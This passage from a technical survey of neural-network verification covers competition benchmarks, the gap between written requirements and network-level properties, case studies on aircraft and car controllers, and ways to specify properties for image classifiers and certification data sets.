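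Reluplex split far less than in the worst case. For every property, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 69 or fewer, out of 300 units. After splitting on about a tenth of the units, Reluplex could often settle the rest from the bounds alone.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The best current measure of verification tools is the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), in which the organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools. The regular track had 3,373 cases across 24 benchmarks, and each case consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 regular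 benchmarks and eight teams.

The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy benchmark. Three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds per combination, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. The verifier PyRAT proved each of the first 45 cases in under three seconds. These appear to be property 1 on the 45 networks, for which Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours when it succeeded. Some of this gain comes from faster hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

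The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and solved 3,164 cases in the regular track, or 93.8%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It solved 46%, so a large part of the benchmark set does not need more computationally intensive methods.

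| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Time limit per case | Cases | Most solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | same class throughout a region around a sentence and its rewordings | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | correct advisories | 116 seconds | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | robustness, monotonicity, output ranges | about 6 minutes on average | 62 | 100% |
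| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | local robustness | 100 seconds | 200 | 61.5% (another tool claimed 100%) |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | local robustness | 8 minutes | 45 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | local robustness | 100 seconds | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | local robustness | 100 seconds | 200 | 89% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | robustness to changes in one or more pixels | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 100% |

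A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, so most of the network's units are known to stay either active or inactive. The transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The transformer benchmark also excludes the images that a basic method could verify.

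The 93.8% figure is not an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed in an engineering project. Almost a third of the cases come from the small sentence classifiers. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and proposers often filter cases by difficulty. "Solved" also covers counterexamples as well as proofs, and 1,182 of the winner's 3,164 answers were counterexamples. The sentence classifiers violated 662 of their 1,080 properties. For traffic signs, every solved case was a counterexample.

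A property can also count as "solved" without a proof from a sound method. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the network's outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition credited it with 204 of them. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT claimed to have solved all 200 properties, while no other tool solved more than 123. The benchmark's proposers had already removed most of the images with counterexamples, so a false claim would probably go unnoticed. Because of this, and because ACT lost points for ten wrong results on other benchmarks, its 100% score needs confirmation.

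A new benchmark gives a better idea of verifiers' limits. Its six image classifiers come from certified training, which trains networks so that verifiers can prove more about them. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% timed out overall, and 14% timed out for one of the networks. The competition used 60 of these properties, deliberately including many slow ones, and the best tool solved 63.3%.

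Certified training also lowers accuracy. For each network, Ladner and colleagues report the standard accuracy, which is the share of test images it classifies correctly, and the certified accuracy, which is the share it classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proved local robustness. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the most accurate network for pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range had a standard accuracy of 85.4% and a certified accuracy of 60.3%. For changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the range, the best results were 57.7% and 35.5%. These accuracies are too low for a detector that needs 93%, as SMIRK's did. At present, an engineer may be unable to get proofs for an image-processing network that is accurate enough to be useful.

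### What a proof covers

A successful proof covers every point of X, which makes it a stronger result than any amount of testing can provide. Developers had previously tested ACAS X in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in the networks. However, the proof concerns one mathematical function with one set of weights. It does not automatically carry over to the deployed software, where rounding errors may change the outputs, or to the same network after retraining. The verifier may also have had a bug.

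A proof covers only inputs in the specified set X. Proving local robustness at 200 test images covers 200 tiny regions in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a camera image recorded in service will almost never fall into any of them. Engineers can use the share of successful proofs to estimate how often the network is robust on similar images, but this is a statistical claim that depends on how well the test images represent the operational design domain.

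A proof can be almost worthless if Y is weak. For example, a verifier would prove that y is at most 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1 for both the correct absolute-value network and the faulty one, which returns 2 when the input is −4. Local robustness has the same weakness. A pedestrian detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is locally robust at every input, for any δ, even though it misses every pedestrian. A robustness proof therefore needs separate evidence that the label at the centre of the region is correct.

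A proof about the network's output may not establish the safety claim about the system. The ACAS Xu properties concern the scores the networks give to advisories, while the safety claim is that aircraft do not collide. Katz and colleagues left to future work the task of verifying that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. That would require a model of how both aircraft move after each advisory.

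For networks that read images, it may not be possible to write down the set of inputs X that matters. The AMLAS guidance warned that a guarantee against small pixel changes reveals little about rain, yet *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, observes that studies of attacks on vision systems often consider only changes of bounded size. Fog can change every pixel by far more than 8/255 and leave a runway recognisable, while many of the images within such a bound contain patterns of noise that no camera would produce. The report also notes that formal verification often cannot handle semantic properties, because they typically have no analytical form. Whether an image contains a pedestrian is one such property.

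## How does a written requirement become a checkable property?

Many networks take physical quantities such as distance, speed and angle as inputs, rather than images, so engineers can state both the relevant inputs and the acceptable outputs in ordinary units. A verifier can't use a requirement written in metres directly, because a proof about the network applies to rescaled numbers. The surrounding software usually rescales each measurement before the network receives it, often to a number between 0 and 1, because networks learn best when their inputs are of similar size.

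*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the problem space, where quantities have units such as metres and seconds, from the embedding space, which contains the network's numbers. The embedding gap separates a requirement in the problem space from the equivalent property in the embedding space. Daggitt and colleagues argue that engineers had no practical way to cross this gap with a proof. Network verifiers can't analyse arbitrary scaling code, and general-purpose proof tools can't handle properties over thousands of network inputs.

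### One requirement in four forms

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a changing cross-wind. A sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line. At each time step, a small network receives the current and previous readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. On its way to the solver, the requirement takes four forms:

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
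| Sentence | If the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres, the car never leaves the road. |
| Formula in metres | If x and p are between −3.25 and 3.25, then c + 2x − p is between −1.25 and 1.25. |
| Property of the network's numbers | If x0 and x1 are between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 is between 2.75 and 5.25. |
| Solver queries | Find x0 and x1 in that range for which 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 is at most 2.75. Then find x0 and x1 in that range for which it is at least 5.25. |

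Here x is the current reading, p the previous one and c the change in velocity. The network's versions of these are x0, x1 and y0.

The sentence is about the car and the formula is about the controller, so the step between them needs some physics. If the wind stayed constant and the controller did nothing, the car would move as far in the next step as it did in the last. The controller's correction and any shift in the wind add to this:

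next position = 2 × current position − previous position + c + wind shift.

The controller only has sensor readings, which differ from the true positions by up to 0.25 metres. The expression c + 2x − p counts the current reading x twice and the previous reading p once, so these errors add at most 0.75 metres. The wind shift adds at most 1 metre. If c + 2x − p stays between −1.25 and 1.25, the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which keeps the car on the road. The next reading is then less than 3.25 metres from the centre, so the formula applies again at the next step, and the argument covers a journey of any length.

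The step from metres to network numbers is ordinary algebra. The software scales positions from −4 to 4 metres with

e(x) = (x + 4)/8,

so −3.25 becomes 0.75/8 = 0.09375 and 3.25 becomes 7.25/8 = 0.90625. The output condition also contains x and p, so it has to change too. Substituting x = 8x0 − 4 and p = 8x1 − 4 turns 2x − p into 16x0 − 8x1 − 4, and moving the 4 to the other side gives the limits 2.75 and 5.25. The network's output needs no scaling here, so c is simply y0.

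Finally, the solver needs the property in negated form. The sum can be too low or too high, so this takes two queries.

### A valid proof about the wrong region

The queries use scaled values instead of metres, so a mistake in them is hard to spot. Suppose an engineer writes them by hand and takes the input limits from an older design, whose sensor range was −10 to 10 metres. Under that scaling, ±3.25 metres becomes 0.3375 and 0.6625. The solver finds no counterexample between these limits, and its proof is valid. But in the scaling this network uses, those limits correspond to −1.3 and 1.3 metres, so the proof doesn't cover a car that is 2 or 3 metres from the centre. If the readings are 2 and then 3 metres and the network makes no correction, the car will be at 4 metres one step later, even in a steady wind.

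If the engineer had also used the old scaling in the output condition, every correct network would have failed the query, and somebody would have looked for the reason. A mistake that makes a property too weak is harder to catch than one that makes it too strong, because it tends to produce a proof, which people file, rather than a counterexample, which they would investigate.

The mistake can also be in the car's software. Suppose the queries are right and the network computes c = p − 2x exactly, which satisfies the formula. With an accurate sensor, the car then never gets more than 1 metre from the centre. But if the car's software uses the old scaling, every distance reaches the network at 40% of its true size. If the wind speed then rises by 1 in each of three consecutive steps, the car moves to 1 metre from the centre, then 2.2, then 3.04, and is off the road. The network's inputs never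 leave the verified range, so a monitor that checks only those inputs would not raise an alarm. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), defines a learned component as the model together with the processing before and after it, and this example shows why that is the right boundary.

Some quantities don't scale naturally. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe an input that can only be yes or no, encoded as 0 or 1. Verifying the two values separately takes much more computation as the number of such inputs grows, so engineers usually let the input be anything from 0 to 1. A proof over the whole range still covers 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 may describe a situation that can't exist.

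### Writing the requirement once

A team that wants to train a network for this property, verify it and use the result in a larger proof needs the requirement in three different formats. Without a common language, the team can rely only on someone's judgement that the three versions agree. VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries, makes this harder to judge. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that users must negate properties themselves, that a one-line robustness property can take a couple of thousand lines, and that the format had no formally defined meaning. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) supplies a precise syntax, a type system and a formal semantics. The semantics defines what a query means but does not show that the query matches the requirement.

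Vehicle is a language and compiler for writing the requirement once, in the problem space. For the car, the specification is about 25 lines long. It gives the limits in metres and includes the scaling function, so a specialist in vehicle control could check it without knowing about verifiers.

For training, the compiler turns the specification into a loss function, which measures how badly the network violates the property at sampled inputs. If c + 2x − p is 1.75 for some pair of readings, for example, it is 0.5 above the limit, and training adjusts the network to reduce the excess. This makes a later proof more likely to succeed but does not guarantee that the property holds.

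For verification, the compiler does the algebra described above and sends the queries to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres. The compiler applies the same scaling function to the input limits and the output condition, which prevents the hand-copying mistake. Vehicle can verify only what Marabou can. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so the compiler rejects a specification with a logarithmic scale and gives the reason in an error message.

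The third output is code for Agda, a proof assistant, which checks mathematical proofs written by people. In Agda, Daggitt and colleagues proved that the car stays on the road for any sequence of permitted wind shifts and sensor errors, provided the controller satisfies the formula in metres. Marabou verified that the network satisfies the corresponding property of its own numbers, and Vehicle connected the two results. In an expanded version of the paper, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues say they believe this is the first complete modular proof of a program containing a neural network that uses both an automatic verifier and a proof assistant. They also call the example a toy, and the formula c = p − 2x could indeed replace the network.

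Several steps in this process still depend on trust. Agda accepts Vehicle's report that verification succeeded without checking Marabou's result, and Vehicle compares a stored fingerprint of the network file with the current file to detect any later change to the network. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that the translations for training and verification preserve the meaning of the specification, but not that the translation to Agda does. The compiler itself is a Haskell program, so it could contain a bug despite the existing proofs. Vehicle also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. It takes the scaling function from the specification, so somebody must still check that the car's software uses the same one.

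### A collision-avoidance network that had already flown

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports a study in which engineers at Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, translated requirements by hand for a Boeing network that had already been flight-tested with two aircraft. The network has eight inputs, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. It outputs a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second in either direction. It was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which penalised it for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft and rewarded it for returning to the planned route.

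"Stay at least 2,000 metres from the intruder" is a requirement about two moving aircraft, and no algorithm can decide every question of this kind for a network that steers a non-linear system. The team therefore checked a single moment. If the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart, can the network choose a turn that makes the distance shrink? The distance changes at the rate

v_i cos α − v_o cos φ,

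where v_i and v_o are the speeds of the intruder and the network's own aircraft. The angle α is between the intruder's heading and the line joining the aircraft, and φ is between that line and the own aircraft's heading after the turn.

Marabou can't handle cosines. But if the speeds are equal and both angles are between 0 and 180 degrees, the distance shrinks exactly when α is greater than φ, because the cosine decreases over that range. This simplifies to the linear condition that the turn made in the next second, counted as positive to the right, is greater than the difference between the two headings. The team looked only at differences of less than 3 degrees, since at larger differences the network can't command a fast enough turn to affect the answer.

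The simplification limits the result to equal speeds. The team also had to fix one of three inputs in each analysis, because the three are linked by a sine. However, the condition is more exact than an instruction to "turn away". If the intruder is on the right and its course converges by 2 degrees, a 1-degree turn to the left is a turn away, but the aircraft still get closer.

Marabou found violations at every intruder angle the team sampled. The team also specified the expected behaviour in six encounters, and the network violated it in five, including the head-on case, where it was supposed to turn. The network behaved as expected when the aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. The team attributed the violations to the training simulator, which had rarely produced the critical situations.

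In a separate robustness check, changing the inputs by 0.02 was enough to switch the command from a strong left turn to a right turn. The embedding gap affects this number too. The input ranges suggest that 0.02 corresponds to 3.6 degrees for an angle and a 2% difference in relative speed. Whether the network is fragile in practice depends on how accurately the aircraft measures each quantity, which a single value of δ does not show.

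Each counterexample describes a single moment. The team did not show that an aircraft starting from a normal position could reach that state, and proposed investigating this in future work. The counterexamples are still good evidence against the network, because a safety case would have to explain why each one can't occur. In the flight test, a separate monitor could switch from the network to a backup planner.

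### When every listed property holds

A retrained network could pass all six encounters and still mishandle an intruder approaching from the left. The encounters include an intruder approaching from the right but none from the left, and the separation check sampled only angles from 0 to 180 degrees, which cover one side of the aircraft. The geometry is symmetrical, but nothing in the reported training ensures that the network's behavior is too. Cofer's list of assurance challenges for machine learning starts with the question "Are requirements complete?" Verification can't settle that, because a verifier checks only the properties somebody has written down.

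The proof about the car is correct, but its formal meaning of "stays on the road" has similar gaps. The formula treats the car as a point, so a car 2.9 metres from the centre counts as being on the road, even though nearly half of it would be over the edge. The requirement limits how fast the wind speed changes, but not how high it can get. If it rises by 1 at every step for 100 steps, the controller has to match it with a sideways velocity of about 100, which the model permits but no real car could manage. Daggitt and colleagues state this assumption as a simplification.

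Engineers can find some omissions by comparing the properties with the operational design domain. Agogino and colleagues include how well the model's inputs and data cover the requirements as part of the evidence for certification. A map of the inputs to which at least one property applies would show that the approach from the left is missing, but it would not show that a property is too weak, such as one that requires a turn but doesn't require the turn to be sufficient.

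ACAS Xu was an unusually favourable case because it had a lookup table with an answer for every situation, which researchers could compare the networks with. But Cofer observes that such applications don't need machine learning, and developers use it to save memory or computing time. So the networks that are easiest to specify completely are often the ones engineers could most easily do without. Somebody also has to show that the table itself reflects what people want. The Boeing network had no such table, only rewards and penalties, which do not prescribe the correct turn in a given situation.

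### Language models as translators

Formalising requirements takes time and expertise, so researchers have tried to give the job to large language models. Most of this work concerns conventional control software and linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for how conditions change over a series of time steps. In LTL, G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". "If the spacecraft is in pitch search and has not found the sun, it shall switch to roll search at the next step" becomes

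G((pitch_search and sun_not_found) → X roll_search).

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, tested a system on 79 production requirements for spacecraft control and reported 85% precision and 88% recall. If these measures have their usual meaning, about one in seven of the properties the system generated was wrong, and it missed about one in eight of those it should have generated.

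General-purpose models do badly on such documents because much of a sentence's meaning depends on information outside it. In one requirement, the software must change mode when the rotation rates on all axes have been below 0.15 degrees per second for 44.8 seconds. An engineer knows from the interface tables that a variable called dwCount records this time. A language model tends to split the phrase into meaningless pieces or leave out the "next step" operator, which can produce a valid formula with the wrong meaning. Ma and colleagues therefore build a dictionary from the interface tables, with help from experts, and make the model fill in a template with fields for the mode, condition, timing and action. Fixed rules then convert the template into LTL. Even so, their paper gives the condition as dwCount > 44.8 seconds in one place and dwCount ≤ 44.8 in another. This is probably a misprint,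 but in a specification the second version would make the software change mode before the spacecraft was stable.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) examined 112 requirements from two aerospace systems and found that language models are good at identifying individual conditions but struggle to combine them. In one example, the model missed that the formula should require an output "eventually", because the system needs time to compute it. Grammar checks can't catch such errors. *VeriTrans* (2026), which describes another translation system, explicitly leaves correctness of meaning out of scope, because several formulas can plausibly fit one sentence and choosing between them generally takes domain knowledge or human judgement.

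Work on neural networks themselves is at an earlier stage. In *Talking with Verifiers*, Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn sentences into verification queries. For a network that assesses credit risk from a table of customer data, the models identified the right feature in 98% of cases and the right operation in 98% to 100%, and the step that locates the feature among the network's inputs made no errors. Results were much worse for images, where the best single configuration found the object named in the sentence only 55% of the time.

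Elboher and colleagues judged the results themselves and did not run a user study, so the high scores on tables don't show that the queries capture what users want. In one of their examples, a credit decision "should not change for applicants younger than 50", but the constraint they suggest is that age is at most 50, which includes applicants who are exactly 50. The error is harmless if the network passes, because the proof covers slightly more than the user asked for. But if the only counterexamples are applicants aged 50, the network fails verification even though it meets the user's requirement. The procedure asks the user to approve the located inputs before the system generates the numerical constraint, so the user could approve the right column and never see the wrong limit.

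## What can be specified when a network reads images?

The car controller and the Boeing network received positions, speeds and angles, so engineers could write requirements in those quantities and convert the units. A network that detects pedestrians receives pixels. A 224 by 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, and a verifier can check "detect every pedestrian" only if it is written as a property of those numbers.

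The output condition, that the network must report a pedestrian, is easy to write. The input condition would have to be a formula that is true for every image showing a pedestrian and false for every other image. It would have to accept the image after the pedestrian takes one step to the left, which changes thousands of pixel values, and reject it if a life-size photograph of the same person on a bus shelter takes the pedestrian's place, which changes hardly any. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes the same point about stop signs. A formula would have to capture the position, shape, colour and angle of every possible sign, and anyone who had such a formula could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

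Researchers have therefore looked for properties that can be written as formulas and are close enough to the requirement to be useful. Each property introduces a new assumption, which a safety case would have to support separately.

### Changes to one image

A local robustness proof doesn't cover a different pedestrian, fog, or a pedestrian's legs hidden behind a parked car, because each changes many pixels by more than the proof allows.

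The proved region can be very small. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues studied a Boeing network that labels objects as people, vehicles or something unknown. They picked 20 images that the network classified correctly and gave the verifier two hours for each. It proved all 20 robust to changes of up to 0.0001 in every pixel value. For changes of up to 0.001, it proved six, found counterexamples for two and timed out on twelve. For changes of up to 0.01, it proved none and found counterexamples for ten. One brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit camera is 1/255, or about 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the proofs cover only changes too small for such a camera to record.

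Engineers can allow larger changes if they describe them with a few parameters. To change the brightness, they add the same number b to every pixel of the original image x₀:

x(b) = x₀ + b, for b between −0.2 and 0.2.

They can put this formula in front of the network as an extra layer, so the verifier handles one input, b, instead of 150,528. Contrast works similarly, and blur can be expressed as a mixture of the image and a blurred copy. Rotation is harder because pixel values don't change linearly with the angle, so the verifier has to put upper and lower bounds on them.

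Such a proof covers every value of the parameter, but only for one original image. It also assumes that the formula resembles what happens in front of the camera. Dusk doesn't darken every pixel equally, and it makes drivers switch on their headlights. Rotating the image imitates a tilted camera, but when a pedestrian turns around, no formula can compute their back from a picture of their front. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, add that two existing methods for such changes either alter the training process or need a full model of how the image forms, which may be impractical.

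### A second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues replace the missing formula with another network. If f is the network that drives the car and g is a "specification network" trained only to recognise stop signs, the property is

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

It applies to every possible image x, not only to those near a chosen photograph. The verifier analyses both networks together, on the same input. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes that VNN-LIB, as the verification competition had adopted it, could not express properties involving several networks. Xie and colleagues had to extend Marabou for this purpose.

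The new assumption is that g recognises the concept correctly. Suppose that f and g both look for pedestrians, and the property is that f reports one whenever g does:

| Image shows | g reports a pedestrian | f reports a pedestrian | Result for this image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | yes | yes | property holds, and f is right |
| Pedestrian | yes | no | counterexample that exposes a real fault in f |
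| Pedestrian | no | no | property holds, although f misses the pedestrian |
| Traffic cone | yes | yes | property holds, although f is wrong |
| Traffic cone | yes | no | counterexample, although f is right |

If a team trained both networks on SMIRK's three training figures, none of whom wears work clothes, both might miss a construction worker. The verifier would report no violation, because the property doesn't require anything of f when g outputs "no".

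A successful proof shows that f detects every pedestrian that g detects, so if g misses 2% of pedestrians, f misses at most 2%. But only tests can establish g's miss rate, and the team could have run the same tests on f.

To avoid systematic errors, Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data and preferably with a different architecture. This helps to find faults but makes a proof less likely. Suppose each network misses 2% of pedestrians and their errors are independent. Then f also misses 2% of the pedestrians that g detects, and each of those is a counterexample. The proof can succeed only if g misses every pedestrian that f misses. The method seems more useful for finding images on which the two networks disagree, which a person can then examine.

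Xie and colleagues ran small experiments. For German traffic signs, they reduced the images to 16 by 16 pixels and used specification networks with three hidden layers of five units each. The verifier proved the property for ten kinds of sign in all five repetitions. On handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, which timed out. They believe the low resolution explains the success on traffic signs. But some specification networks may have rarely or never output "yes", which would also make the property easy to satisfy. Xie and colleagues don't report how accurate those networks were.

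They also used a specification network to exclude meaningless images, an autoencoder that works like SMIRK's anomaly detector. The property applies only to images that the autoencoder reconstructs with a small error. Without this condition, the counterexamples for handwritten digits were often random noise, but the ones they show with it resemble digits. However, the condition also excludes real images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, which might include SMIRK's construction worker.

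### Generated images

Another way to define the input set is to build a model that produces the images. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for a network that helps steer a small aircraft along a runway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle.

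The team trained a second network, the generator, to produce a runway image from four numbers. Two are the true distance and angle. The other two, each between −1 and 1, represent variation that the first two don't explain, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. The team then connected the generator's output to the steering network's input. The combined network takes these four numbers instead of 128 pixels, so an engineer can specify its input set in metres and degrees. The team proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre.

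The proof assumes that the generator can produce every image the camera will record. The generator was trained on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists further simplifications. The team reduced the images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 pixels in greyscale, and replaced its first generator with a smaller network that was easier to verify.

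A poor generator can make the proof easier because fewer images in the input set leave fewer opportunities for a counterexample. One candidate for the smaller network showed signs of mode collapse, meaning it produced too little variety. To detect this weakness, the team used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. This check is sensible, but it can't reveal situations missing from the training images, such as snow or another aircraft on the runway.

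An exact camera model would avoid the need to train a generator. It calculates each pixel from the camera's position and a description of the scene, so the input set contains every view of that scene. This introduces the assumption that the description is complete. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) consider such a model impractical for their application, finding other aircraft in a camera image, because lighting, weather and background vary too much.

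Another option is to leave out the images and model only the network's errors, for example by assuming that its position estimate is never off by more than a fixed amount. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) finds that earlier methods of this kind offer no guarantee when the images differ from those used to build the model. It proposes verifying a probabilistic model of the system, then checking statistically whether the model fits the deployment environment. This makes the assumption about the network's errors testable, but requires data from each new environment.

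### Concepts inside the network

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) write properties in terms of concepts that people use, such as "if the network predicts a truck, then wheels are more strongly present than ears". They tested this on ResNet18, an image classifier with ten classes. Its first part, the encoder, turns an image into 512 numbers, and its last layer turns those into a score for each class.

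To measure a concept, the team used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that represents both pictures and text as lists of 512 numbers. Captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" give a direction in CLIP's space. The team fitted a linear map from ResNet18's numbers to CLIP's. The strength of "metallic" in an image is the cosine of the angle between the mapped numbers and that direction. Class scores and concept strengths depend on the same 512 ResNet18 numbers, so the verifier needs only the map and the last layer. Each check took a few seconds at most.

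Choosing the region was difficult because most combinations of pixel values don't form a meaningful picture, and nobody knows how to define the set of realistic images mathematically. The team took the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 numbers among images of one class and checked everything in between. The properties held only in small regions. A few of the smaller regions had no violations, but each contained only one valid input.

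Mangal and colleagues state that the verification is sound only relative to the way they measure concepts. The verification also can't correct the encoder's errors. In one of their examples, ResNet18 misclassifies a plane as a ship. CLIP classifies the plane correctly when given the image itself, but classifies ResNet18's mapped numbers as a ship too. The concepts then match the prediction but not the picture. Likewise, if an encoder misses a pedestrian, the concept "pedestrian" could be weak in the numbers it produces, and the answer "no pedestrian" would then satisfy the property.

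Later work tries to connect concepts to the image or to check the reasoning that follows them. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025), one network selects some of the concepts found in an image, and a second network must classify the image from those alone. This limits what the decision can depend on, but a wrong concept can still lead to a wrong decision. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ties each concept to a particular area of the image, with accuracy on medical images comparable to that of earlier concept models. A person can then check whether the concept was found in the right place, but only image by image, so the check doesn't prove anything about new images.

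*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) separates perception from reasoning. A model writes a medical report with separate sections for findings and conclusions. A second step translates the findings into logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusions follow from them under rules that clinicians have reviewed. This can expose a diagnosis that the findings don't support. But if the model overlooked a tumour, the report can be wrong and still pass the check.

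### The data set as the requirement

Certification work generally describes the task through examples instead. Gariel and colleagues at the autonomous-flight company Xwing write that good performance in any weather is difficult or impossible to specify formally. They ask the developer for a separate certification data set, and the claim to support is that acceptable performance on this set implies acceptable performance in the operational domain.

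That inference is reasonable only if the data cover the whole domain, including its edges, so the developer must list the domain's conditions and estimate how often each occurs. Durand and colleagues want developers to trace data to requirements, much as they already trace code, and recommend numerical indicators of coverage. They acknowledge that the US aviation authority's work on one such indicator is still limited to a single artificial neuron.

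The data should also be representative, with each condition about as common as it will be in service. This conflicts with the need to cover rare conditions. If one approach in 10,000 takes place in fog at night, a representative set of 10,000 approaches contains about one such approach, which is too few to measure how well the network performs in those conditions. Durand and colleagues therefore suggest adding rare cases and weighting the results by how likely each case is. Gariel and colleagues propose separate error limits for particular situations, since missing a nearby aircraft is worse than missing a distant one.

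Labels need the same care as written requirements, because the label determines which answer counts as correct. A box drawn around the wrong object is a wrong requirement, and if the same mistake occurs in the training and test data, the network can learn it and still pass the test. Like AMLAS, both Xwing papers require developers to document changes to the data and to keep the certification images separate. Gariel and colleagues would prefer another organisation to collect the certification images, but require separate flights at a minimum.

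### A classifier for runway signs

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, apply this approach to a hypothetical system that finds and reads airport signs while an aircraft taxis. They consider three uses of the same network. If it only reads signs aloud to the pilot, a failure has little effect on safety, so they assign it level D. If it can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, it is level C. On an aircraft that steers itself by the signs, it would be level B or A.

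The written requirements show that the embedding gap exists for images too. The system must recognise a sign less than 75 metres away, while the network must recognise one that is 10 to 30 pixels high. A sign's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. If it is 10 pixels high at 75 metres, it reaches 30 pixels at 25 metres, and the network's requirement does not cover it at shorter distances. The system only has to recognise signs within 20 degrees of straight ahead, so this may not matter for a sign more than about 9 metres to the side. A safety case would have to include that argument and the camera's geometry. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily and do not make the argument.

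The team found no public collection of airport sign images, so it used a flight simulator to build a set of 500 images from four airports, in different weather and at different times of day. It shuffled them and used 55% for training, 15% for tuning and 30% for testing. It also labelled about 50 real images from cockpit videos. The network had to find more than 95% of the signs, with a box that overlapped the true one by more than half. On the simulated and real test images together, it found more than 99%. The paper calls this figure "precision", but it is the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present, which is normally called recall and doesn't count false alarms.

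A separate group of robustness tests does include images without signs, where the network should report nothing. It also includes images of signs in poor light or visibility, where the network may either detect the sign correctly or report nothing. A network that never reported anything would pass all of these tests, so they are useful only alongside the ordinary ones.

For level D, Dmitriev and colleagues treat the written requirements and the training images together as the high-level requirements in DO-178C. Reviewers checked that the images were accurate, consistent and in line with the written requirements. The team kept each test image in a folder named after the requirement it tests, which provides the trace links. They conclude that a developer can meet all the necessary objectives for level D with this approach.

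That conclusion is plausible, but the 99% result is weaker than it looks. At first the network did worse on the test images than on those used for tuning. The team examined the failures, added data for conditions with too few examples, corrected inaccurate boxes and retrained, repeating this until the network passed. This meant the final test images were no longer independent in the sense AMLAS requires. Random shuffling can also put views of the same sign in both the training and test sets. The team later trained the network further on the real images, and does not describe another set of real images for testing the retrained network.

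Fifty real images would be too few anyway. If each shows one sign, a network that finds only 95% of signs has about an 8% chance of finding all 50. Dmitriev and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the concept, and they leave the right proportion of real to simulated images to future work. They did not test with a physical camera or on aircraft hardware.

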